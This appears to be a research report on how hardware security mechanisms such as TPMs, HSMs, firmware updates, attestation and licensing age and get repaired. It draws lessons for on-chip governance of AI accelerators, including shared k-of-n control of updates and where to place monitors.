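The best test of whether people can repair security chips already in use came in 2017. Researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two other institutions found that a software library on Infineon's chips generated weak RSA keys. RSA, a common method for signatures and encryption, is secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the matching public key, but with these keys the private key could be worked out.

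According to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the researchers found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February. They agreed to wait eight months before announcing it so that Infineon and other companies could prepare fixes, and they published their disclosure on 16 October. The flaw affected chips made as early as 2012, so by then it had been present for at least five years.

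Nobody knew exactly how many devices had the flaw. CRoCS had confirmed about 760,000 weak keys and thought the total could be 100 to 1,000 times higher (76 million to 760 million). Leyden (2017), in *Never mind the WPA2 drama... Details emerge of TPM key cockup*, put the number of affected cryptographic modules at about a third of the worldwide total. The chips were also in identity cards and security tokens. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) cites a news report on 750,000 Estonian identity cards.

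Infineon couldn't complete the repair by itself:

| Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|
| Infineon | Correct the code that generated keys |
| Computer makers such as HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu | Release updates for their own products |
| Microsoft | Protect Windows users until firmware updates were ready |
| Owners | Install the update and replace their weak keys |

BSI's *Analysis of Microsoft's Interim Measures against CVE-2017-15361* says that the flaw, which made TPMs generate weak keys, was in the TPM's firmware and not in Windows, but that Microsoft added temporary protections because the problem was so serious. New firmware stopped the chip from generating more weak keys but couldn't strengthen the ones it had already made. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) told owners that they would also have to re-enrol in any security services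 they used. The repair had no clear end date because it depended on what each owner did.

The flaw didn't affect keys for elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA. CRoCS suggested switching to another algorithm as one way to avoid the problem. A TPM 2.0 chip could offer that choice, but a TPM 1.2 chip had only RSA. Algorithm agility was a response to the weakness of SHA-1, but it also helped with this unrelated flaw.

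An equivalent flaw in an accelerator's identity key could be harder to repair. That key is part of the silicon, so the owner can't generate a replacement. The verifier might have to stop trusting every affected GPU, and the owners would then have to buy new ones to regain its trust.

CRoCS notes that some products with the Infineon flaw were certified under the US standard FIPS 140-2 or under the international standard Common Criteria at EAL5+, a fairly high level. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, its TPM was certified under Common Criteria at EAL4, which the company describes as moderate.

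### What a FIPS certificate covers

The main certification for HSMs is FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic devices and software. NIST and the Canadian government run the certification programme, called the *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. An independent laboratory tests each product, or "module," and NIST and its Canadian partner review the results. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules.

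There are four levels, which differ most clearly in the physical protection they require:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production quality; a program with no hardware of its own can qualify |
| 2 | Tampering must leave visible signs |
| 3 | The module has a hard casing and erases its keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | The module also detects a break-in through the casing and protects itself against extreme temperatures and voltages |

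A certificate applies to one exact version of the firmware. If the manufacturer fixes a fault, the corrected version has no certificate until it goes through certification again. Until then, the owner may have to choose between a certified version with a known fault and a corrected version without a certificate.

Some owners of certified HSMs apparently turn the certified mode off. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) repeats a claim by a sales engineer at a large HSM maker that over 90% of customers who buy certified HSMs do this. The figure is second-hand and comes from one unnamed person, so the true share could be very different. The same essay describes a certified YubiKey, a small security token, that was less secure than the ordinary version because of the self-tests FIPS required.

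Certification can also take a long time. The website sec-certs tracks modules awaiting NIST's review after laboratory testing. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel networking module shows that the module spent 341 days on NIST's list, including 250 before the review began. The site also shows that a storage product from SK hynix was still waiting after 254 days. These are only two examples, and NIST isn't responsible for every delay. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a review can't start until the laboratory pays a fee, and later steps may depend on the laboratory or the manufacturer.

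The better-known OpenSSL, a cryptographic library that much of the internet uses, took longer. It added two post-quantum algorithms in April 2025. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, points out that OpenSSL received its certificate for them in November 2026, about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products then had to package and test the certified version.

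If regulators accepted only certified firmware on accelerators, a 19-month delay would use up most of the two years between NVIDIA's generations. The certified part would therefore have to be small and change rarely. OpenSSL's certificate already works somewhat like this. Another company can reuse it under its own name if it leaves the certified module unchanged, even if the rest of its product differs.

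### How a standard retires

FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001. NIST opened its validation programme to the successor standard, FIPS 140-3, in September 2020. Six years later, on 21 September 2026, it moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*).

The products didn't stop working on that day. Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, quotes NIST's advice that federal agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases. Agencies can keep using them in existing systems. A regulator could retire an old attestation standard similarly, by refusing it on new accelerators while still accepting it on older ones. Owners could then keep using their older accelerators, but the weaker hardware would remain in use.

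The next change will be harder because it involves the algorithms themselves. In October 2026 NIST published the final version of its plan for post-quantum cryptography, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, which discourages their use without banning it. A new root of trust for accelerators would probably not become widespread until around 2030 or later.

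Some HSM makers have begun to support post-quantum algorithms, but a buyer who needs a certified post-quantum HSM today has very few to choose from. Hurst found that 23 of 854 modules with FIPS 140-3 records supported at least one of NIST's two main post-quantum algorithms. Six of the 23 were HSMs, and all six support ML-DSA, the signature scheme that would matter for attestation.

### Replacing the HSMs that protect the internet's root key

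A small set of HSMs holds one of the most important keys on the internet, the root key-signing key (KSK) of the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and the chain of signatures starts with the KSK. ICANN, which coordinates DNS, keeps the private part of the key in HSMs at two sites in the US. Its IANA department uses them in a formal ceremony about four times a year.

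These HSMs need regular replacement even when nothing goes wrong. *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (Kim, 2015) gives their batteries an expected life of 10 years, of which the manufacturer guaranteed only the first five. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists eight HSMs that were introduced between 2015 and early 2022 and that IANA has since destroyed. They lasted between four and a half and seven years, averaging about six.

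In April 2023, IANA learned that the manufacturer of its HSM, the Keyper, was leaving the business and would offer no successor. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that it had chosen the Keyper partly because no other viable device had a Level 4 certificate. The Keyper also couldn't transfer its private key to another company's HSM. This restriction is a sensible precaution against theft, but it meant that IANA couldn't change suppliers without changing the key.

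IANA bought spare Keyper HSMs to gain time. Its *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans* reports that IANA had them by July 2023 and was talking to other manufacturers. Davies, who manages IANA's services, wrote that IANA hoped to keep the old devices running for at least five more years, perhaps by fitting new batteries.

IANA had been about to create a new root key on the Keypers, and it went ahead to keep its options open. It never used that key because, according to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, the key would have outlived the manufacturer's support for the hardware.

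| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | IANA learns that the manufacturer is ending production |
| February 2024 | ICANN publishes its plan to change HSMs |
| April 2024 | IANA creates a new root key on the new HSMs |
| January 2025 | ICANN publishes the public part of the new key |
| October 2026 | The new key starts signing |
| January 2027 | ICANN is due to revoke the old key |
| April 2027 | IANA is due to delete the old key |

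ICANN had to relax its own rules to choose the Luna USB HSM 7 from Thales, because its published practice required Level 4 and the Luna was only a candidate for Level 3. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) argues that the main difference between the two levels was active tamper monitoring, which needs constant power and so makes the battery a possible point of failure. ICANN would also respond the same way to a break-in at its sites at either level.

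The Luna didn't yet have its FIPS 140-3 certificate when ICANN wrote the plan. IANA decided it could create the key anyway, provided the certificate arrived before IANA used the key. The two and a half years between creating the key and using it left enough time for a long wait for certification.

Most of that time was for getting the new key onto other people's DNS servers around the world, because servers that check signatures needed it before ICANN started using it. Many servers add a new key automatically, and according to a presentation to NOG.fi, a Finnish group of network operators, these trusted the new key about 30 days after ICANN published it. ICANN allowed 21 months in all, which gave operators time to find and update the rest.

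The change took place on 11 October 2026, and ICANN announced four days later that it had gone to plan. ICANN had also received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The replacement took three and a half years from the manufacturer's announcement to the new key's first use.

A second key for the root zone was much easier to move to new HSMs. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, signs the daily data with its own key and replaces that key every three months. It also used Keypers. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced on 10 June 2025 that Verisign would switch to Thales HSMs on 1 July, with a plan for going back if anything went wrong. DNS servers already accepted frequent changes of Verisign's key because the root key signs each new one, so nobody else had to prepare.

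The work will continue after ICANN deletes the old root key. IANA plans to introduce six more HSMs and create another root key in April 2027. ICANN has also proposed changing the root key's algorithm. Its *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) describes 12 responses that range from broad support to technical concerns.

### How far the comparison goes

TPMs and HSMs lasted mainly because their jobs don't depend on what a computer is used for. A TPM hashes a word processor the same way it hashes a video game, and an HSM signs whatever data an authorised person gives it. Attestation on an accelerator has the same advantage, but a compute meter has to count arithmetic that changes with the chip's design and number formats, and neither TPMs nor HSMs have ever had to do anything similar.

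Even a narrow mechanism like the TPM can still go out of date when what counts as one computer changes. Intel and AMD added hardware support for virtual machines in 2005 and 2006, which made it common for one PC or server to run several operating systems at once. TPM 1.2 had no good way to share one chip among them, and Pirker and Haas list this as one of the reasons for TPM 2.0. NVIDIA similarly had to extend accelerator attestation from single GPUs to groups of eight and then to racks.

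The history of the DNS root key applies more to a chip maker's key than to an individual chip's. A new GPU comes with its own key and a certificate from NVIDIA, so a verifier that already trusts NVIDIA doesn't have to prepare for it. But if NVIDIA had to replace the key at the top of its certificate chain, every verifier would need to get the new one, as DNS servers did. A few official verifiers under a treaty could make this change much faster than the whole internet could.

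The comparison with on-chip AI governance is weakest on owners' incentives. BitLocker protects the owner's files and an HSM protects the owner's keys, so both owners want the hardware to work. After the Infineon flaw, owners had good reason to install the update because their own keys were at risk. An AI developer trying to avoid a limit on training would have the opposite incentive and might prefer to keep faulty firmware for as long as possible. The Infineon case is therefore a best case for owners' cooperation with repairs.

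Tamper protection also has to do more for an accelerator than for an HSM. A thief gets nothing useful from an HSM that has erased its keys, but an accelerator without its keys could still train models. For some uses, Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently. They think evidence of tampering would be enough if the aim is only to verify what a developer has done, because an owner who wants to stay in the agreement would not want inspectors to find any.

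ICANN can also protect its HSMs in ways that would be impossible for accelerators. It keeps a handful of them in safes, and at least three of the seven authorised officers at a site must take part before anyone can use the key. There are more than 20 million frontier AI chips, most of them in buildings owned by the companies under inspection. The HSMs are switched off most of the time, while an H100 can draw 700 watts continuously, and any enclosure has to let that heat out.

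Rare faults also become expensive at this scale. If a tamper sensor gave one false alarm per 1,000 devices each year, an organisation with eight HSMs could expect one about every 125 years, while a company with 100,000 accelerators could expect about two a week. If each false alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the company would lose about $3 million a year.

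## Can firmware updates keep a mechanism valid, and who controls them?

Firmware updates can keep an on-chip governance mechanism valid if the problem is in its checking logic, its classifier or its counting rules. They can't add a missing sensor, replace a key built into the silicon or make a slow monitor faster. Updates help only if someone keeps writing them and the chip's owner installs them. An owner who wants to avoid a rule has good reason not to install updates, so a mechanism that enforces rules has to make updating compulsory. Compulsory updating gives whoever signs the updates power over every chip that needs them.

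### How a chip decides what to run

Secure boot makes a device refuse firmware that lacks the right signature. Rollback protection makes it refuse old versions too, even if their signatures are genuine. With both features, which Petrie and Aarne describe, an update works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives the new firmware a version number and signs it.
2. When the device starts, it checks the signature with a public key it already holds.
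3. It compares the version number with a minimum in its secure memory, and rejects the firmware if the number is too low.
4. If the firmware passes both checks, the device runs it.

Suppose version 7 of a compute meter's firmware undercounts 4-bit operations, and version 8 corrects the mistake and raises the minimum allowed version to 8. The owner then can't reinstall version 7, even though the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid.

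If every release raised the minimum version, an owner could not undo an update that turned out to be faulty. Intel avoids this by using a separate "security version number". Scott_R_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, writes in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* that Intel may raise this number when a release fixes a security problem. An ordinary release can leave it unchanged, so the owner can still return to the earlier version.

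### What an update can repair

| Fault | Can new firmware repair it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the checking logic | Yes | The logic is code |
| A classifier that mislabels work on a new chip | Yes | Its maker can retrain it on new recordings |
| A wrong figure for operations per instruction | Usually | The counter must record each kind of instruction separately |
| A new arithmetic unit with no counter | No | The firmware never receives the data |
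| An identity key with an unsafe signature scheme | Usually not | A new key would need the old one to vouch for it |
| A monitor slower than the link it inspects | No | The circuits set the speed |

Intel similarly says that most of the parts its processors' security depends on can change after sale, including the microcode (the processor's lowest-level instructions), the system firmware and the BIOS settings. The only exceptions it lists are the processor's circuitry and the fuses that hold its keys.

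Updates can sometimes add a new mechanism as well as repair an existing one. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small programmable processors, and one group of them has access to everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. New firmware could therefore turn some of these processors into a monitor, even on accelerators that customers already own. Secure boot would stop a regulator from installing that firmware without the manufacturer's help.

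### Intel's deadlines for updating

Intel was using attestation to push owners to update long before anyone proposed this for AI chips. When Intel fixes a flaw in SGX, its protected mode for CPUs, it publishes new reference values, and processors without the fix eventually get the status "out of date." A verifier can then refuse to trust them.

Intel delays this change to give owners time to update. In its original attestation service, every verifier had to accept the same grace period, although some wanted a longer one and others wanted none. The service also kept each computer anonymous, so a verifier often had no control over the computers it checked. Intel worried that an immediate change would cut off large numbers of users who hadn't had a chance to update.

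Under its newer system, Intel lets verifiers choose between "early" reference values and default ones released later. At first, the early values came out on the day Intel disclosed a flaw, and the default values followed six to eight weeks later. Intel has since lengthened that gap to 12 months, so a verifier that uses the default values may accept a processor with a publicly known flaw for a year after the early values appear.

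A verifier can also write its own rule. One of Intel's examples accepts any processor whose firmware level is dated within the last seven months. If that date is 15 January, the processor passes until 15 August, even if Intel releases a fix in February. An AI regulator could set a shorter limit for flaws that affect a compute meter's readings than for other flaws.

Deadlines can slip when updates cause problems. Intel planned to start enforcing one set of fixes through its main attestation service on 19 July 2022, but later moved the target to 18 April 2023 at the latest. Intel said it postponed enforcement after feedback from partners and reports of faults on some products. The fixes still worked against the flaws. A regulator that required a new meter could likewise have to choose between delaying the rule and disrupting thousands of accelerators.

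The maintainer can also make the test too strict by mistake. From mid-May 2025, Intel's service required a more extensive update than some processors needed, so a computer with an adequate fix could have received a worse result than it should have. The mistake affected verifiers that had requested the newest reference values. Intel planned to correct it for three processor families on 8 August.

Support eventually ends. Intel closed its original SGX attestation service on 2 April 2025, explaining that many products that used it were past the end of their servicing life. The replacement requires a hardware feature called flexible launch control. Older processors without this feature could still run SGX programs, but no software update could make them work with the replacement.

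Newer processors will reach a similar limit. When ordinary support for a product ends, Intel may offer further updates for a fee. Once the product's servicing life is over, Intel stops looking for flaws in it. Intel says that after the next security update to the reference values, the product can no longer get a positive result when checked against the newest set.

This is a sensible way to protect a customer's secrets, because the customer can choose not to send data to an unsupported machine. It works less well for AI governance, since an accelerator that fails attestation can still train a model. A regulator who wanted to keep monitoring older chips, such as the Ampere generation, would need the manufacturer to promise to support them for as long as they remained useful.

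### When Microsoft's certificates expired

PCs have a version of secure boot, called Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 8. The PC's firmware keeps a list of certificates for software it may start and another list of software it must block. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the PC's manufacturer usually holds the top key, which controls a second set of keys belonging to Microsoft and sometimes to the manufacturer. Anyone who holds a key from the second set can change both lists.

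Microsoft's original certificates, issued in 2011, expired in 2026. The certificate that approves changes to the lists expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' startup software on 27 June, and the one for the program that starts Windows on 19 October. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023, but they had to reach PCs from many manufacturers.

A PC without the new certificates still starts and gets ordinary Windows updates. But it can't get new protection for the startup process, including fixes for newly discovered flaws and additions to the list of blocked software. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says most personal PCs will receive the replacements automatically, but some will first need new firmware from their manufacturer, which may be available only if the PC is still within its support period.

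Microsoft let old PCs gradually become less secure instead of shutting them down. That was right for home computers, but a chip that enforced a treaty might have to stop working when its approval expired, because otherwise its owner could keep using it under old rules. Missing an update would then have much more serious consequences.

The update system needs maintenance too. Some certificates that PCs use to verify Microsoft's update servers will expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that administrators will need to take action on some versions of Windows. Similarly, an accelerator stored for several years might need an update before it could verify the source of its updates.

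### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA has tried to restrict one workload on its own chips. In February 2021 it began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter that detected Ethereum cryptocurrency mining and cut its speed by about half. Miners had been buying so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find them. NVIDIA said the limiter relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware.

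Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA released a driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said it had accidentally included internal development code, and withdrew the driver. A signature would not have prevented this, since it shows only who released the software. A minimum version number can at least force owners to replace a faulty release once the maintainer notices the mistake.

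NVIDIA added limiters to more cards in May 2021. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. The switch removed the limiter's purpose less than 19 months after it first went on sale, and no update could restore that purpose.

This is an extreme case, because AI training is unlikely to disappear overnight. But a training classifier also detects particular workload patterns, and developers change their methods for reasons unrelated to regulation. New firmware can update the classifier to detect a new pattern, but someone has to notice that the old one no longer matters. NVIDIA was enforcing its own sales policy, so it could choose its target and drop it freely. A regulator would usually need the chip maker's help to do either.

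### Sharing control of updates

With ordinary firmware, the manufacturer alone decides which updates a chip will accept. A flexHEG's checking processor could instead require approval from several parties. Petrie and colleagues say that anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control its rules.

Petrie and Aarne propose a "*k* of *n*" system, in which *n* parties hold signing keys and the processor accepts an update if it has valid signatures from at least *k* of them. The processor computes a hash of the new firmware and checks each signature against its list of authorised signers, ignoring unknown signers and counting each party only once.

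If an update needs approval from 4 of 5 parties, any two can block it but one alone can't. In general, if *k* of *n* parties must approve, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them. Raising *k* therefore makes it harder to impose a bad rule, but also easier to block a good one.

Different changes could need different majorities. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number within a range that everyone had already accepted. The parties could then do routine maintenance quickly, such as adding an operations-per-instruction figure for a new number format, but would need broader agreement to lower the compute limit. An update could also change the list of signers or the majorities that later updates need.

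*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a stricter starting point for a treaty, in which a few major states or blocs act as approvers and all of them must sign any new firmware. Smaller states could share one approver's position. Giving each approver a veto makes it harder for one group to use the rules against another, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses.

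The drawback is that the rules can be only as strict as the approver most willing to take risks will accept. Adding approvers slows agreement, and an approver could block a purely technical repair to gain leverage in another dispute. Majority voting is an alternative, but according to the paper, major states would probably insist on enough votes to block changes anyway.

### Why attestation can rely on voluntary updates

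A mechanism that only reports on a chip can leave updating to the owner. The signed report includes the firmware version, so a verifier knows which rules the chip was checking. If a treaty requires version 8 and a data centre's report lists version 7, inspectors can reject the report and ask why the owner hasn't updated.

Enforcement is different because the chip has to stop a prohibited job. If firmware version 8 lowers a limit, an owner who stays on version 7 keeps the old limit. Petrie and Aarne propose a licence that the chip needs to keep working. Each licence lasts a fixed time and names the lowest firmware version the chip may use. The checking processor stops the accelerator if the licence runs out or the firmware is too old.

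The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive a licence, since someone can deliver the licence by any means. For sites that need frequent renewals but can't risk leaks, Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which carry data in only one direction.

RAND's "Offline Licensing" design is similar. In Ansari's summary, a GPU whose licence has expired runs at 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock processor features. The comparison suggests that licensing is commercially practical, but Intel's customers buy licences to add features, while an AI developer would need one to keep the full performance it had already bought.

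A licence's length determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. Suppose an operator renews a three-month licence on 1 March and the authorities publish a stricter rule the next day. The operator can ignore the rule until 1 June, when the next licence will require the new firmware. If operators' renewal dates were spread evenly through the year, the average delay would be about six weeks.

A lot of training can happen in that time. The last column below shows how much computation 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform before the new rule reached them.

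| Licence length | Renewals per year | Longest delay | Computation during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| One month | 12 | 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Three months | 4 | 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Even a one-week licence would give a training run enough time to pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a three-month licence would give it enough time to reach three times California's threshold. Shorter licences reduce the delay, but each renewal adds a chance that a lost message or a dispute will stop a data centre. A three-month delay may be acceptable for a gradual rule change, but it is too long for an urgent repair.

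*International Security Applications* describes a variant in which the firmware itself expires. The approvers would set each version's lifetime, perhaps one month for the first releases, when they expect to find bugs, and longer once the firmware is stable. They might have to shorten it again if AI development sped up.

Because versions expire, every flexHEG could lock down at once if the approvers can't agree on the next one. The paper therefore proposes letting some of the approvers extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then quietly keep using the old ones in its own data centres. Requiring two signatures out of three would let two states refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Attestation would help by showing which version each chip was running. The paper also suggests keeping the approvers' own keys in devices that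 can't sign two conflicting versions, but leaves the details to further research.

### A fallback that nobody can take away

A guaranteed fallback version would limit what the approvers could do. When its licence or firmware expired, the accelerator would switch to a permanent set of restrictive rules instead of stopping. These might slow the chip down or permit only small jobs. *International Security Applications* compares them to a bill of rights, because no later update could remove the owner's right to that much computation. According to the paper, this would probably be very difficult technically in early flexHEGs.

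The right amount is hard to choose because a generous fallback allows the kind of training a treaty is meant to prevent, while a very restrictive one gives owners little protection. At RAND's 1%, the 100,000 H100s from the earlier example would take almost ten months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with about a month at 10%. Better training methods would also let owners do more with any fixed allowance over time.

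Petrie and Aarne identify a more serious problem with repairs, which is that the approvers can't force one on the fallback. If they could replace the fallback whenever they liked, it would no longer be a guarantee. If researchers found that the fallback allowed much larger jobs than its designers intended, the approvers could publish a corrected version, but an owner who benefited from the mistake could decline to install it.

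The same problem affects a "ratchet," under which rules may only become more permissive. Owners wouldn't have to fear stricter rules later, but the approvers couldn't tighten the rules in response to new evidence or force owners to fix a flaw. *International Security Applications* suggests a ratchet might work if a major incident led states to begin with very strict rules and add exceptions as they learned which workloads were safe.

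### Back doors and kill switches

Whoever signs a chip's updates can change what the chip does. The signer might add a legitimate new rule, hidden surveillance, or a kill switch that disables the chip remotely. This power exists even without AI governance, since NVIDIA already signs its GPUs' firmware. But owners can usually decline an update they distrust. Compulsory updates remove that protection, which makes them more useful for enforcement and more alarming to owners.

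China raised such concerns publicly on 31 July 2025, when its cyber regulator said it had met NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with the company's chips. The US had recently signalled that it might allow sales of the H20 to resume. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed US experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. The quoted statement contains no technical evidence for this.

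NVIDIA replied in August that its chips had no such features and shouldn't have them, using the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It distinguished these from software features that the user controls, which makes a voluntary location service acceptable. Its November 2026 requirement that overseas neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence blurs that distinction, because those customers still run the software but can no longer freely refuse it.

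The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, makes a related argument against the Chip Security Act. It warns that a mechanism built to disable smuggled chips could let attackers disable legitimate ones, including chips in hospitals and critical infrastructure. It also expects older chips to keep old vulnerabilities as the rules change. Firmware updates could fix some of these vulnerabilities, but not flaws in the silicon itself or in chips the manufacturer no longer supports.

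The group compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in its design in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. CAIS Action Fund replies that Clipper was designed to let the government read private messages and needed special hardware, while a ping-based location check needs only software and can't read a chip's data or switch the chip off. This is a good answer for location checks, but it doesn't help the case for licences, which are meant to stop a chip under certain conditions.

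The main response to concerns about who controls licences is to require shared approval. If updates needed signatures from both the US and China, neither could use them to disable the other's accelerators without its consent. Refusing to renew a licence is a separate power, so renewals would need their own rules. Shared control of the flexHEG also wouldn't cover the accelerator's ordinary firmware, which its manufacturer would still sign. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept one authority having that much leverage. Ansari also notes that nobody has designed a shared system in detail and rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative.

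Open designs would help against hidden functions, because each state could examine an update before signing it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying processors from three manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and acting on the majority result. If one processor had a back door, the other two could override its result, though a faulty or malicious processor might still disrupt the chip.

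The Chip Security Act's supporters reply more directly that the bill doesn't require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A location check under the Act could therefore report that a chip had moved, but the Act couldn't require the chip to stop working.

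The clause limits only what officials can demand under this law, so Congress could still require more later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that the Senate's 2025 bill also told officials to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. If the clause stays in the final law, though, the required mechanisms would only have to report, so they would not need the power to force updates.

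## Which designs are meant to work across chip generations, and what do they give up?

Monitors that measure things all accelerators have in common, such as power use and network traffic, are the easiest to move to a new chip generation, but they reveal the least about what a chip is computing. Monitors that read a chip's memory or instructions reveal much more, but engineers have to adapt them to each new design. No published proposal avoids this trade-off. Some reduce it by having operators declare their work and checking samples of that work, and others combine several kinds of evidence.

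### What each measurement reveals

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data for a monitor and prefer those that are similar on every type of accelerator, because they need less customisation.

| Source | What it can reveal | What a new accelerator may change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contents | The model's architecture and data | How the chip arranges its data |
| Instructions | Which operations the chip performs | The instructions themselves |
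| Performance counters | Numbers of operations and memory accesses | Which events the chip counts |
| Network traffic | How many accelerators work together and what they exchange | The links' speed and sometimes their design |
| Power use | Roughly how hard the chip is working, and on what kind of job | The normal pattern for each kind of job |

Even the most portable measurements need some new work. Inspectors could fit the same current probe around a new accelerator's power cables, for example, but would have to make new recordings to interpret the probe's readings.

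### Four ways to build a flexHEG

The flexHEG design keeps as much of the monitor as possible in a part that doesn't change with the accelerator. Its checking processor is a general-purpose computer, so its maintainers can add rules in software. Because the processor is separate from the accelerator, its designers could publish its whole design for auditors without revealing the chip maker's trade secrets. It wouldn't need to be very powerful. Petrie and Aarne suggest it should be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing blocks on a Blackwell chip, about 0.5% of the total.

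They describe four forms:

| Form | What it sees | Work for a new accelerator | Time to deploy | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into the accelerator | Potentially everything | Integration into each design | 3.7 to 7.9 years | The chip maker and its factory |
| Retrofitted | Power, network traffic and perhaps memory | New connections, and perhaps a faster processor | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Whoever makes and installs the added part |
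| Firmware | The chip's internal state | New firmware, signed by the manufacturer | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | The manufacturer |
| Software on the server | The programs and data that the operator loads | Support for the new chip's protected mode | Probably the soonest | The makers of the CPU and accelerator |

Petrie and Aarne also suggest building the checks into high-bandwidth memory, which all leading accelerators use, rather than into the accelerator's main chip. Memory is simpler than the rest of the accelerator and varies less between makers, so one design might work in several companies' products. Memory makers would first have to add suitable processors to it, which some are already trying to do for other reasons.

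A retrofitted monitor could go in a spare expansion slot and read the accelerator's memory, if the manufacturer allowed this. It could also replace the server's management module. Data centres can already swap some of these modules without replacing the motherboard, but the accelerator's data doesn't pass through them, so a monitor there would give less reliable readings.

Software is the easiest form to try. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been developing systems that use keys in the server's hardware to sign a record of the software and data that went into a model. An auditor with detailed logs can then check how the developer trained it. But the developer can run another program that keeps no record, so software alone can support a claim about one model but can't show that the developer trained no others. Petrie and Aarne think this may be enough for domestic rules, and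 that checks written for such systems could later move to dedicated hardware.

### How large should the enclosure be?

The protective enclosure also depends on the accelerator, because it has to fit around the chip and let out its heat, which can reach 1,200 watts for a B200. An enclosure around a whole server tray or rack is easier to reuse, because engineers can build it to the rack's standard dimensions instead of fitting it closely around each new chip.

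Larger enclosures are harder to maintain, though. If 5% of accelerators need repair each year, an enclosure around one accelerator would have a 95% chance of staying closed all year, but one around 72 would have only a 2.5% chance. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the rack can keep working after a few failures. This suits NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks better than Google's TPU networks, where one failed chip makes it harder to route data between the others.

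An enclosure can be fairly simple if it only has to show signs of tampering. Inspectors could then open a random sample. If someone had tampered with 1% of the enclosures in a large data centre, inspecting 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one tampered enclosure. This calculation doesn't depend on the type of accelerator inside.

### A monitor in the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outsiders to modify. Each card connects an accelerator, or the server that holds it, to the wider data-centre network. A flexHEG's checking processor placed in the card could inspect and encrypt the data passing through, and decide which other accelerators could read it. The processor could treat the accelerator as a black box, so the processor's designers would need little help from the chip maker.

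Amazon provides a commercial precedent. It uses its own network cards in its version of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, and its Nitro cards already handle security tasks for its cloud service. But the change could be expensive for large cloud companies like Amazon, which have built their own network hardware and procedures and would have to replace or adapt them.

A network card has to keep up with faster links, and current models handle up to 100 gigabytes per second. It can also monitor less of the workload as racks get larger, because the GPUs in a rack exchange most of their data over NVLink. With eight-GPU servers, the cards can monitor all traffic between servers, but in a 72-GPU rack they can't monitor anything the 72 GPUs send each other over NVLink.

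This gap is acceptable for rules on very large training runs. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would need almost three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to connect many racks, and the network cards would then detect the traffic between them. The cards would be much less useful for rules on smaller jobs.

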